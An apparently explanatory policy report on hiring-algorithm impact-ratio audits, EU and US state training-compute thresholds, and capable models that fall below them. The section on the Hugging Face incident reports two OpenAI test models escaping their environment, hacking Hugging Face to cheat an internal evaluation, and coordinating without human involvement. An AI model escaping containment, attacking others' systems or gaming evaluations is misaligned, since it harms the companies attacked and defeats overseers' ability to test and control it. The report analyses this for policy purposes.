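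The EEOC's 2023 guidance on hiring algorithms, *Select Issues*, advised employers to ask vendors whether they had used the four-fifths rule or a test of statistical significance, since courts often prefer the significance test. It warned that employers could be liable even if a vendor had assured them that its tool was fair. The agency removed the document from its website in January 2025.

### What a passing ratio can hide

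Most hiring models give each applicant a score, and somebody has to choose the pass mark. Suppose two groups' scores follow the same bell curve, except that group B's average is half a standard deviation lower. The impact ratio then depends heavily on the pass mark.

| Pass mark | Group A passing | Group B passing | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below group A's average | 84% | 69% | 0.82 |
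| Group A's average | 50% | 31% | 0.62 |
| One standard deviation above group A's average | 16% | 7% | 0.42 |

A vendor could test its model with the lowest of these marks and truthfully report that it passes. If an employer then interviews the highest scorers first and stops when it has filled the job, its real ratio will be closer to the one in the bottom row. Raghavan and Kim note that rankings can influence later decisions in this way after the first screen has passed its test. Ratios also multiply across stages, so three rounds with a ratio of 0.85 each produce an overall ratio of 0.61.

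Merging groups can hide a disparity too. Suppose 100 white men, 100 white women, 100 Black men and 100 Black women apply for a job, and the employer selects 50 from each of the first three groups and 30 Black women. The selection rates are 50 percent for men and 40 percent for women, a ratio of 0.80. The rates for white and Black applicants are also 50 and 40 percent, so the employer passes both comparisons, even though the rate for Black women is only 0.60 times the rate for everyone else. The EEOC told employers in 1979 that they need not compare such subgroups, reasoning that a neutral procedure with no adverse impact by race or sex was unlikely to have one on a combination of the two. By 2023, the agency was treating discrimination against a combined group, such as Asian women, as a possible basis for a claim.

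Whether a model passes depends on the applicants it is tested on, and before release the developer chooses them. If a model selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women in the test data, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.75. Adding ten well-qualified women, all of whom the model selects, raises the women's rate to 36 percent and the ratio to 0.91, although the model will treat real applicants as it did before. Test results can also mislead by accident, since a model that passes on data from New York may fail in Atlanta, or in New York a few years later. For some products, the pool of applicants is hard to define. When software searches a networking site and recommends ten people to a recruiter, nobody has applied, so the developer can calculate the ratio against all members, members in the same industry or only those with certain qualifications. A regulator cannot easily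 supply a common test set, because models take different inputs, such as interview videos or answers to a particular questionnaire.

The ratio also doesn't measure how accurately the model predicts job performance. Suppose half of 100 men and half of 100 women would do a job well. A model selects 50 men, 40 of whom would be good at it, and picks 50 women at random, 25 of whom would be. The ratio is 1.0, but the model rejects 25 capable women and only 10 capable men. The women it selects will also do worse on average than the men, which may reinforce the employer's prejudices. Psychologists call a gap in accuracy between groups differential validity. Detecting it requires data on how people performed, which employers never have for the applicants they rejected. Developers have such data for the people in their training set, so Raghavan and Kim propose that audits before release should report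 accuracy for each group and whether the same score means the same thing for each.

Finally, a developer can try many models and keep one that passes. Black, Gillis and Hall call this *D-hacking* in their 2024 paper of that name, by analogy with p-hacking. They reviewed evidence that methods for reducing bias are unstable, and ran experiments in which a model chosen for its good fairness score on one sample did worse on new data. For example, suppose a model would select 40 percent of men and 28 percent of women in the long run, a ratio of 0.70. On test data with 200 men and 200 women, it has about a one-in-six chance of reaching 0.8 by luck. If a developer tries 20 such models and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is above 95 percent. In practice the developer would test them all on the same people, so the errors would overlap and the chance would be lower,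 but still well above one in six. Even a conscientious team that searches hard for the fairest model will tend to pick one whose test score overstates its fairness.

Searching among models can also reduce discrimination, because models with nearly the same accuracy often differ widely in their selection rates. A less discriminatory model is a real improvement if its results hold on new data. Whether tuning counts as gaming therefore depends on the results for the next set of applicants, which can't be determined from the ratio on the test data.

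### The vendors' reply

Vendors answer these criticisms by saying that ordinary hiring is worse and that nobody tests it. A recruiter skimming résumés has no impact ratio until an employer calculates one from its records, and the employer can't retrain the recruiter quickly. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest US companies and varied the names. Applications with distinctively Black names drew a response roughly 23 percent of the time, against 25 percent for otherwise similar ones with distinctively white names. The experiment supports the vendors' point about human bias, but it also shows that the test they chose can miss such bias. The ratio of the two response rates is about 0.92, so discrimination based on a name alone would have easily passed the four-fifths rule.

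Raghavan and Kim also see an advantage in the ratio. Measures of accuracy rely on past outcomes, such as performance reviews, and if managers marked women down unfairly, a model that reproduces their reviews will look accurate. Comparing selection rates does not involve the reviews, so their bias cannot distort the result, and a large gap at least prompts someone to ask for the reason. Raghavan and Kim would keep the comparison and add the tests of accuracy for each group. Passing would not make an employer immune from later claims, because immunity would increase the reward for manipulating the audit.

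On balance, the vendors have a good case for measuring selection rates, but not much of one for stopping at 0.8. Whether their software does better than a recruiter depends on the recruiter, the job and the software, and a passing ratio provides little information about any of them.

### New York City's audit law

New York City was the first place to require audits of commercial hiring software. Its Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool in advance. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

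The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, which closes the gap the federal agencies left in 1979. For tools that produce a score, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the whole sample's median. This stops a vendor from choosing a lenient pass mark, but an employer that interviews only the top tenth of applicants learns little about its own ratio from this figure. The law does not require evidence that the tool predicts performance, and it sets no passing ratio. An employer could post a ratio of 0.5 and comply in full, though it would then have published evidence for a disparate-impact claim against itself.

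The most important threshold in New York is the definition of a covered tool, which contains no number. The law applies to software that "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. The city's rules interpret this to mean that the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached by other means. An employer whose recruiters give a score and an interview equal weight is outside the law, and in practice each employer decides for itself whether it is covered. A firm can therefore move its tool outside the definition without changing the number being measured.

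Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, a situation they call "null compliance." An employer with nothing posted might use no such software, might have decided that its software fell outside the definition, or might be ignoring its duties.

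Nearly all the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8, but this is weak evidence of bunching because the sample, like a sample of published p-values, is skewed toward favorable results. An employer with a bad ratio has a strong incentive to conclude that its tool is not covered, or to stop using it. Eighteen employers are also too few for a density test. The high ratios could reflect fair tools, tuned tools or selective publication, and nobody outside the companies has the data to distinguish these explanations.

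The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which was responsible for it, relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. About three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline were misrouted. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Complaints are unlikely to work well for enforcing this kind of law, because applicants rejected by software usually don't know that it was involved, let alone what its impact ratio was.

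### Federal enforcement in late 2026

The federal government has turned against disparate-impact liability. An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to give such cases low priority, and the EEOC decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Kalpana Kotagal, the EEOC's only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected that employers were increasingly relying on AI tools that can contain biases. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports a similar retreat at the Federal Trade Commission.

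The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (June 2026) sets out the legal argument. The office, which is part of the Justice Department and advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that unequal outcomes matter only as evidence of probable intentional discrimination, though it did not reject disparate impact altogether. On its reading, an employer only has to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and tests are presumed to be job-related. Applicants have to prove that the particular practice caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative would cause a smaller one. The office singled out the guidelines' validation requirements, which include 34 "essential" items of documentation for one type of study.

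Much of the opinion is about incentives. The office argued that because almost every hiring practice has an adverse impact on some group, employers who fear liability will adjust their decisions by race until their selection rates look safe. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a fire department promotion exam because white candidates had done better, and lost in the Supreme Court in 2009. Raghavan and Kim also worry that employers and developers will adjust their practices to meet the threshold, but they want regulators to ask for better evidence, whereas the Office of Legal Counsel wants the threshold to carry much less weight.

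Developers who tune models to pass now face conflicting advice. In 2023, the EEOC told employers that they could generally adjust a tool during development to reduce its adverse impact, and that rejecting a less discriminatory algorithm might make them liable. In 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel said that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Read literally, that would cover a vendor that deletes a variable to raise a tool's ratio for Black applicants to 0.8.

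The guidelines were still in effect when the office wrote. The EEOC has sent their rescission to the White House, and its regulatory agenda projected that the rescission would become final in November 2026 and take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. The EEOC said its action would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines, but the federal government's personnel office has already removed them from its hiring regulations. In July 2026 the EEOC also proposed to end the reports in which employers count their staff by race and sex. Those reports do not contain selection rates, but they help investigators notice employers whose workforce differs in makeup from the local labour market.

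Rescinding the four-fifths rule would remove it from the EEOC's regulations but leave the statute unchanged. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and the EEOC has never had the power to make substantive rules under that law, as its 2026 regulatory plan acknowledges. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out that the Justice Department's opinion also lacks the force of law, though the firm expects employers to use the opinion's arguments in court. Rejected applicants can still sue. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed a case on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over to proceed against Workday, a large vendor of hiring software. That claim arises under the age-discrimination statute, which the Office of Legal Counsel expressly left alone.

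In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), former EEOC chair Burrows argues that until Congress passes laws on AI, this older law is one of the few ways to hold employers accountable for automated hiring. Burrows says the question to ask of any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. An impact ratio cannot show this, but under the guidelines it was used to decide when an employer had to. Federal investigators no longer ask employers for that evidence, so whether an employer has to provide it now depends largely on private plaintiffs, who rarely have the data to calculate a ratio before they sue.

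## Training-compute thresholds: how compute is counted and what each threshold triggers

Lawmakers have built their rules for the most powerful models around training compute in large part because developers can estimate it months before a model exists. They can do this because they have to reserve the chips and decide how much data to use in advance. A vendor of hiring software, by contrast, can calculate an impact ratio only after its model has scored some applicants.

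### Why lawmakers chose compute

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend the choice of compute by linking it to potential harm. In experiments on "scaling laws", a model's prediction errors fall in a regular way as developers train it with more compute. Models that predict better tend to do better at practical tasks. More capable models can do more harm because people can misuse them and because more people come to rely on them.

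*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, describes the relationship between compute and prediction error as fairly smooth, but the relationship between compute and real-world abilities as uneven. For example, early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute.

The other arguments are practical. Compute is easy to calculate and roughly proportional to what a developer spends, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. It is also hard to hide, since a big training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, and the cloud companies that rent out chips can check how much a customer used without seeing the model's design. Heim and Koessler add that compute is hard to game, because a developer that cuts it will generally get a weaker model. In the notch model, a developer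 therefore loses a lot of value by stopping at the threshold, unless it can recover the lost capability in ways that aren't counted.

### Two ways to estimate it

The usual estimate for a language model is

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. To process one token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

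Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is

C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of California's 10^26. The formula suits "dense" models like this one, which use all their parameters for every token. Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for them N should be the number used per token.

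The second method starts from the hardware:

C = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the developer achieves. Suppose a developer has 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, and achieves 40 percent utilisation. The cluster performs about 6.3 × 10^18 operations per second. It would pass 10^25 operations after 18 days, match Llama's total after 69 days and pass 10^26 after six months.

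The European Commission accepts either method, provided that the developer believes its estimate to be accurate within 30 percent and documents its assumptions. A developer could therefore estimate 8 × 10^24 in good faith and end up over the threshold, at 1.04 × 10^25. Utilisation is the easiest input to understate, and putting it at 35 percent instead of 40 lowers the total by an eighth. Developers often switch to less precise arithmetic because it is faster and cheaper, but this does not reduce their count, because the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision.

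### The EU's thresholds

The first EU threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps decide whether a model is general-purpose. The model must also be able to generate language, or to produce images or video from text. The Commission based the figure on eight models with between 0.6 and 3.8 billion parameters, which took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. It had proposed a different figure in its public consultation, but dropped it because several of the models it was based on were non-commercial research projects.

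A company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must document how it trained and tested the model, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

The second threshold, 10^25 FLOP, triggers the duty to notify and the presumption of systemic risk, which a company can rebut by showing that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. The Commission does not tie "most advanced" to a fixed level of ability, so the level a model must fall short of rises as the leading models improve, while the compute threshold stays fixed. A model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP that only meets last year's standard therefore has a better case each year. The Commission will consider how far the model is above the threshold, and must let the company respond to a draft before rejecting the argument. If it accepts the argument,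 the extra duties end, but the company must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The company can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. If a company passes 10^25 without notifying the Commission, the Commission can designate the model and fine the company. The duties apply from the moment the model met the legal condition, so failing to notify does not postpone them.

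Under a separate test, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, that limit would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company cannot determine or estimate the original compute, the Commission instead uses a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. A company that exceeds the limit when modifying a systemic-risk model takes on the full systemic-risk duties for the new version.

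The Commission chose a fraction instead of a fixed number because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. It acknowledges that few modifications are big enough to qualify at present. The test leaves a gap when unrelated companies split the training. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24, the modified model has taken 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in total. But the second company used less than a third of the original amount, and the first does not have to count the second's compute. Neither would have to notify the Commission, although the Commission could still designate the model.

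These duties have applied since August 2025, and models already on the market then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Amendments to the AI Act in 2026 postponed other parts of the law but not these duties, according to the National Law Review. The 10^25 figure has not changed. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so.

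### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its threshold of 10^26 operations covers the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it based on how well it did.

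Training a model is enough to bring a developer under California's statute, whether or not it releases the model. The EU's duties fall on companies that put a model on the EU market, which includes using it internally for processes essential to a product or service. California also differs from the EU in how it treats companies that modify existing models. It defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. A startup that downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and uses another 10^24 to adapt it would therefore seem to fall outside the law, because another company used almost all the compute.

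The heavier duties depend on a second threshold, annual revenue above $500 million. Because affiliates' revenue counts, a company can't avoid the test by putting its models in a subsidiary that sells nothing. But revenue is a poor guide to how much a company can spend on training. A well-funded startup could pass 10^26 operations on investors' money and owe only the lighter duties. The test also uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a company that first passes $500 million in March has until the following January before it must have a safety framework.

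New York's 2026 amendment to the RAISE Act replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Some summaries still describe the earlier text, including Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), which lists New York as requiring more than $100 million in compute costs. The replacement text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines a frontier model by the 10^26 threshold alone and uses California's wording for counting later training.

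New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. According to Morrison Foerster, the amendment cut New York's maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois enacted its law on 6 July 2026, with the same 10^26 threshold and, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the same revenue test. Unlike the other two states, it requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits and safety frameworks become compulsory a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Crossing the two thresholds will then cost more in Illinois than in California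 or New York. A developer cannot easily avoid the laws by moving, since all three apply to any company whose models are available to the state's residents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

### Two federal thresholds that no longer apply

The 10^26 figure first appeared in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Companies training a model above that threshold had to tell the federal government their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft, and the results of safety tests. The order set a threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025.

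The Biden administration also issued the AI Diffusion Framework in its last days, an export rule that controlled certain models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In May 2025, shortly before companies would have had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the framework.

Federal policy now has no compute threshold for frontier models. According to Crowell & Moring, a 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme for them but lets the director of the National Security Agency decide how much training compute brings a model under it. The Center for Data Innovation reports that a bipartisan draft bill in the House would add a federal definition.

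### What counts as training compute

Two developers with the same model could reach different compute totals because there is no agreed standard for what to include. Published estimates usually cover only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The EU and the states count more than pretraining, and the Commission has explained its rules in much greater detail than the states have.

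| Compute spent on | EU, for the 10^25 threshold | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counted | Counted |
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counted, including discarded samples | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Training other models that the developer merges into this one | Counted | Not mentioned |
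| Training a "parent" model that teaches this one | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Training reward models, which score attempts in reinforcement learning | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Failed or exploratory experiments | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Answering users after release | Not counted | Not mentioned |

Under the Commission's general rule, developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. For the 10^23 threshold, they should count only the compute that directly adjusts the model's parameters.

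Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for use in training. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100, since it needed them to find the 10. Generating data can take a lot of compute. At about two operations per parameter for each token, a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would use roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP to generate a trillion tokens.

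Developers can use the exception for public data to get under the threshold. A developer that used 9 × 10^24 FLOP on training and 1.5 × 10^24 on generating private synthetic data would have to notify the Commission. If it made the data publicly accessible, its total would fall to 9 × 10^24, even though the model would be the same. The Commission makes the exception because such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public material.

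The Commission's exclusion of failed experiments is easier to defend than its exclusion of parent models. Failed experiments improve the final model only through what the researchers learn, and counting them would penalise a company for doing more research. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger parent model, and the smaller model gains abilities that would otherwise have taken far more compute to produce. The Commission leaves out the compute used to train the parent model, which can be most of the total.

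Heim and Koessler would have left out fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well. They argue that research on scaling laws concerns pretraining, and that developers fine-tune a model too many times for repeated measurement to be practical. They also thought these stages used too little compute to matter, usually around 1 percent of pretraining compute and at most about 14 percent for the large models they knew of. But an extra 14 percent would take a model from 9 × 10^24 to just above the EU's threshold. Developers have also used much more compute for reinforcement learning since 2024, so the lawmakers' broader count now looks like the better choice.

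None of the thresholds covers inference, the compute that a model uses to answer a question. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) considers this a serious omission because a model can often do better by reasoning for longer or by making many attempts and choosing the best. In Ansari's example, a developer might match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP by training with only 10^24 and using more compute for each answer. But if a threshold counted inference, a developer could not know before training whether a model would cross it, because the total would depend on how customers used the model after release.

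### How many models the thresholds catch

As of April 2025, Epoch AI knew of about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses Epoch's database to forecast these counts up to 2028. The table gives the median forecasts, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
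|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

They began with the world's total supply of compute for AI. Its annual growth was estimated at 3.4-fold in one source and 6.3-fold in another. They gave the lower figure three times the weight of the higher one, which produced a central estimate of 4.1-fold. They then assumed that developers would use 40 percent of the supply to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent for models released in 2027 and 2028.

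Kumar and Manning then divided the training compute among models. In past years, the largest model usually took 10 to 50 percent of the total, and they allowed for shares as low as 5 percent. About 90 percent of the total went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, and most of the rest to models within a factor of a hundred. Their program filled each size range with randomly drawn models until it used up that range's share of the compute, then counted the models above each threshold. They ran it 1,000 times with different assumptions to get the intervals.

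As a check, they ran the method on 2020 to 2023, and the true counts all fell within its intervals. They had used data from the same years to build the method, so this is weaker support than a test on other years would be. Its estimate for the end of 2024 was 23 models above 10^25, against 24 in Epoch's data, but they had set the size of that year's largest model by hand.

Kumar and Manning's forecast for the number of models above 10^26 may be too high. In mid-2026, Crowell & Moring, writing about the Illinois law, counted only a handful, with about 30 projected by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The count would have to grow quickly to reach even 12, the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range, by December. But companies do not always disclose their compute, so public counts may miss some models.

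The forecasts also differ from the number of regulated models. They include some models that will never be on sale in Europe and some that generate only images or video, and so may not count as general-purpose under the AI Act. They leave out companies that take on duties by modifying a model. Kumar and Manning's main result is that any fixed threshold catches more new models each year than the year before. If the threshold instead moved with the largest training run and caught every new model within a factor of ten of it, the median forecast would stay at 14 to 16 models a year.

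### A first filter or a poor proxy

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, made the best-known case against these rules in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). As Ansari summarises it, she argues that the relationship between training compute and risk can change, and that a model trained with more compute is not always more dangerous. The thresholds are based on the assumption that a given amount of training will keep producing the same level of ability, and they do not account for what developers can add after training.

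Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misjudged the thresholds' purpose. They agree that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, but they would use it only as a first filter and base the choice of safeguards on later tests of the model's abilities. Koessler also treats compute as a first filter in her paper with Schuett and Anderljung.

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP to train in late 2023 would take about 6 × 10^23 three years later. This supports Hooker's claim that the relationship between compute and ability is unstable. Heim and Koessler answer that the change is gradual, so regulators have time to adjust the threshold. People disagree about whether to raise or lower it.

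Their defence works better for harmless models that the filter catches than for dangerous models that it misses. The developer of a harmless model does some unnecessary testing and, in the EU, can ask for an exemption. But if the filter misses a dangerous model, the law may never require the tests that would have revealed the danger. The Commission's power to designate models is only a partial remedy, because the Commission has to learn about the model in some other way. California and New York don't have that power, so Hooker's objection is stronger against their laws than against the AI Act.

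## Powerful models that fall below the compute thresholds

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Many took considerably less, and some models below 10^26 had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Leading labs usually keep these figures secret, and McCandlish acknowledged that the disclosure hurt Anthropic competitively, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. California's law does not count a model below 10^26 as a frontier model, and neither will New York's when it takes effect in January.

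McCandlish did not name the models or give figures for them. McCandlish said only "most", so the largest could have used more compute, as the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum discussion. The statement also covers only released models. Anthropic has at least three unreleased models, and the newest scored 186.3 on its internal capabilities index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its strongest public model.

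McCandlish also did not explain how Anthropic counts compute. He later clarified that the totals include post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining. That leaves open whether they include the compute used to generate synthetic data, or to train a larger model that was then used to train a smaller one.

If Anthropic has trained even one model above 10^26, it is a frontier developer under California law and must keep a public safety framework. A Claude model below that threshold is exempt only from the duties that apply to individual frontier models, such as the report a developer must publish when it deploys one. The EU's threshold is 10^25, so any Claude model between 10^25 and 10^26 is above it.

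### The Hugging Face incident

McCandlish argued that a compute threshold of 10^26 can miss capable models, and gave a July 2026 incident as an example. Two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from a closed test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI staff later said that the models had worked together through message boards, without human involvement.

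OpenAI disclosed the hack itself. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no California rule required the company to do so. Accounts differ on why.

McCandlish blames the compute threshold. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation, which suggests that the problem was the models' stage of development. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, which could refer to the size of the models or the seriousness of what they did.

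The text of the statute helps to sort these out. A developer has to report an event only if it involves a frontier model and also counts as a "critical safety incident". The statute lists four kinds:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
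- a frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The hack compromised a company's systems, but nothing suggests that it injured anyone, which rules out the first and third kinds. The second kind requires that harm from a catastrophic risk actually occurred. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The attack must also be able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind is the closest fit because the models did get around OpenAI's controls, though a lawyer could argue that exploiting a software flaw is not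 deception.

The definition of an incident would probably have excluded the hack even if both models were far above 10^26, so a threshold of 10^25 would not have been enough to make it reportable. The compute threshold may also have excluded the hack, but outsiders cannot check this without OpenAI's training figures.

Testing is the weakest of the three explanations, because the definition of an incident does not require the model to be on the market. The stage of development could still matter, because a model becomes a frontier model when its training passes 10^26 operations, and one that escapes halfway through a large run might not yet qualify. OpenAI's proposal would deal with this. It would also widen the definition of an incident to include conduct that could bypass another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That wording fits the Hugging Face hack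 fairly closely and does not require an injury.

Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans in September, reviving parts of a stricter bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting review appeared on 18 November, and the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises its recommendations, which bear on all three explanations. Under them, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, and expand the reporting of safety incidents. It could also order a company to shut down a model in an emergency.

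These recommendations go well beyond changing the compute threshold. Although they do not single out one defect as the reason SB 53 missed the hack, their breadth is consistent with the threshold being at most part of the problem. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, likewise separates the question of which companies the law should cover from the need for enough information about serious incidents.

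Some of the gaps arose during the bill's passage. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, its sponsors tried to reduce opposition by excluding models below the compute threshold, raising the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, and dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They also removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General make some adjustments by regulation. As a result, changing the 10^26 figure requires a new law, however quickly training methods improve.

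### Better algorithms

A capable model can fall below a threshold because its developer found a more efficient way to train, because of what the developer counted, or because the developer deliberately kept the run small. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gives the first explanation in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which presents data on several generations of Claude models. Kaplan argues that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the article. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP on one training run, even if it put no limit on the pace of its research.

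Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need a great deal of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. But he claims that the total used in a single training run is no longer a good measure of what the resulting model can do. A company could own far more chips than its rivals, spend most of its computing time on experiments, and use what it learned to train a strong model with little compute.

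Outsiders have reached similar conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that a staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said gains in compute efficiency appear to account for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. Nesov guesses that the improvements that became available in 2026 are equivalent to having about three times as much compute. On that guess, if a model like Fable 5 originally took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a developer could now train an equally capable model with 10^26 FLOP. At the slower rate cited earlier, equivalent to doubling compute every nine months, the same saving would take about 14 months.

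The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned soon after California passed SB 53 that efficiency gains could let more capable and riskier models fall below the threshold. It also pointed to models already below it. The law did not cover the latest models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, though tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models.

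DeepSeek's V3 model shows how far below a threshold a strong model can be. The company reported in 2024 that it had trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so the usual formula gives

C ≈ 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is a third of the EU's threshold and about a thirtieth of California's. A dense model that used all 671 billion parameters for every token would have taken 18 times as much compute, or about six times the EU's threshold.

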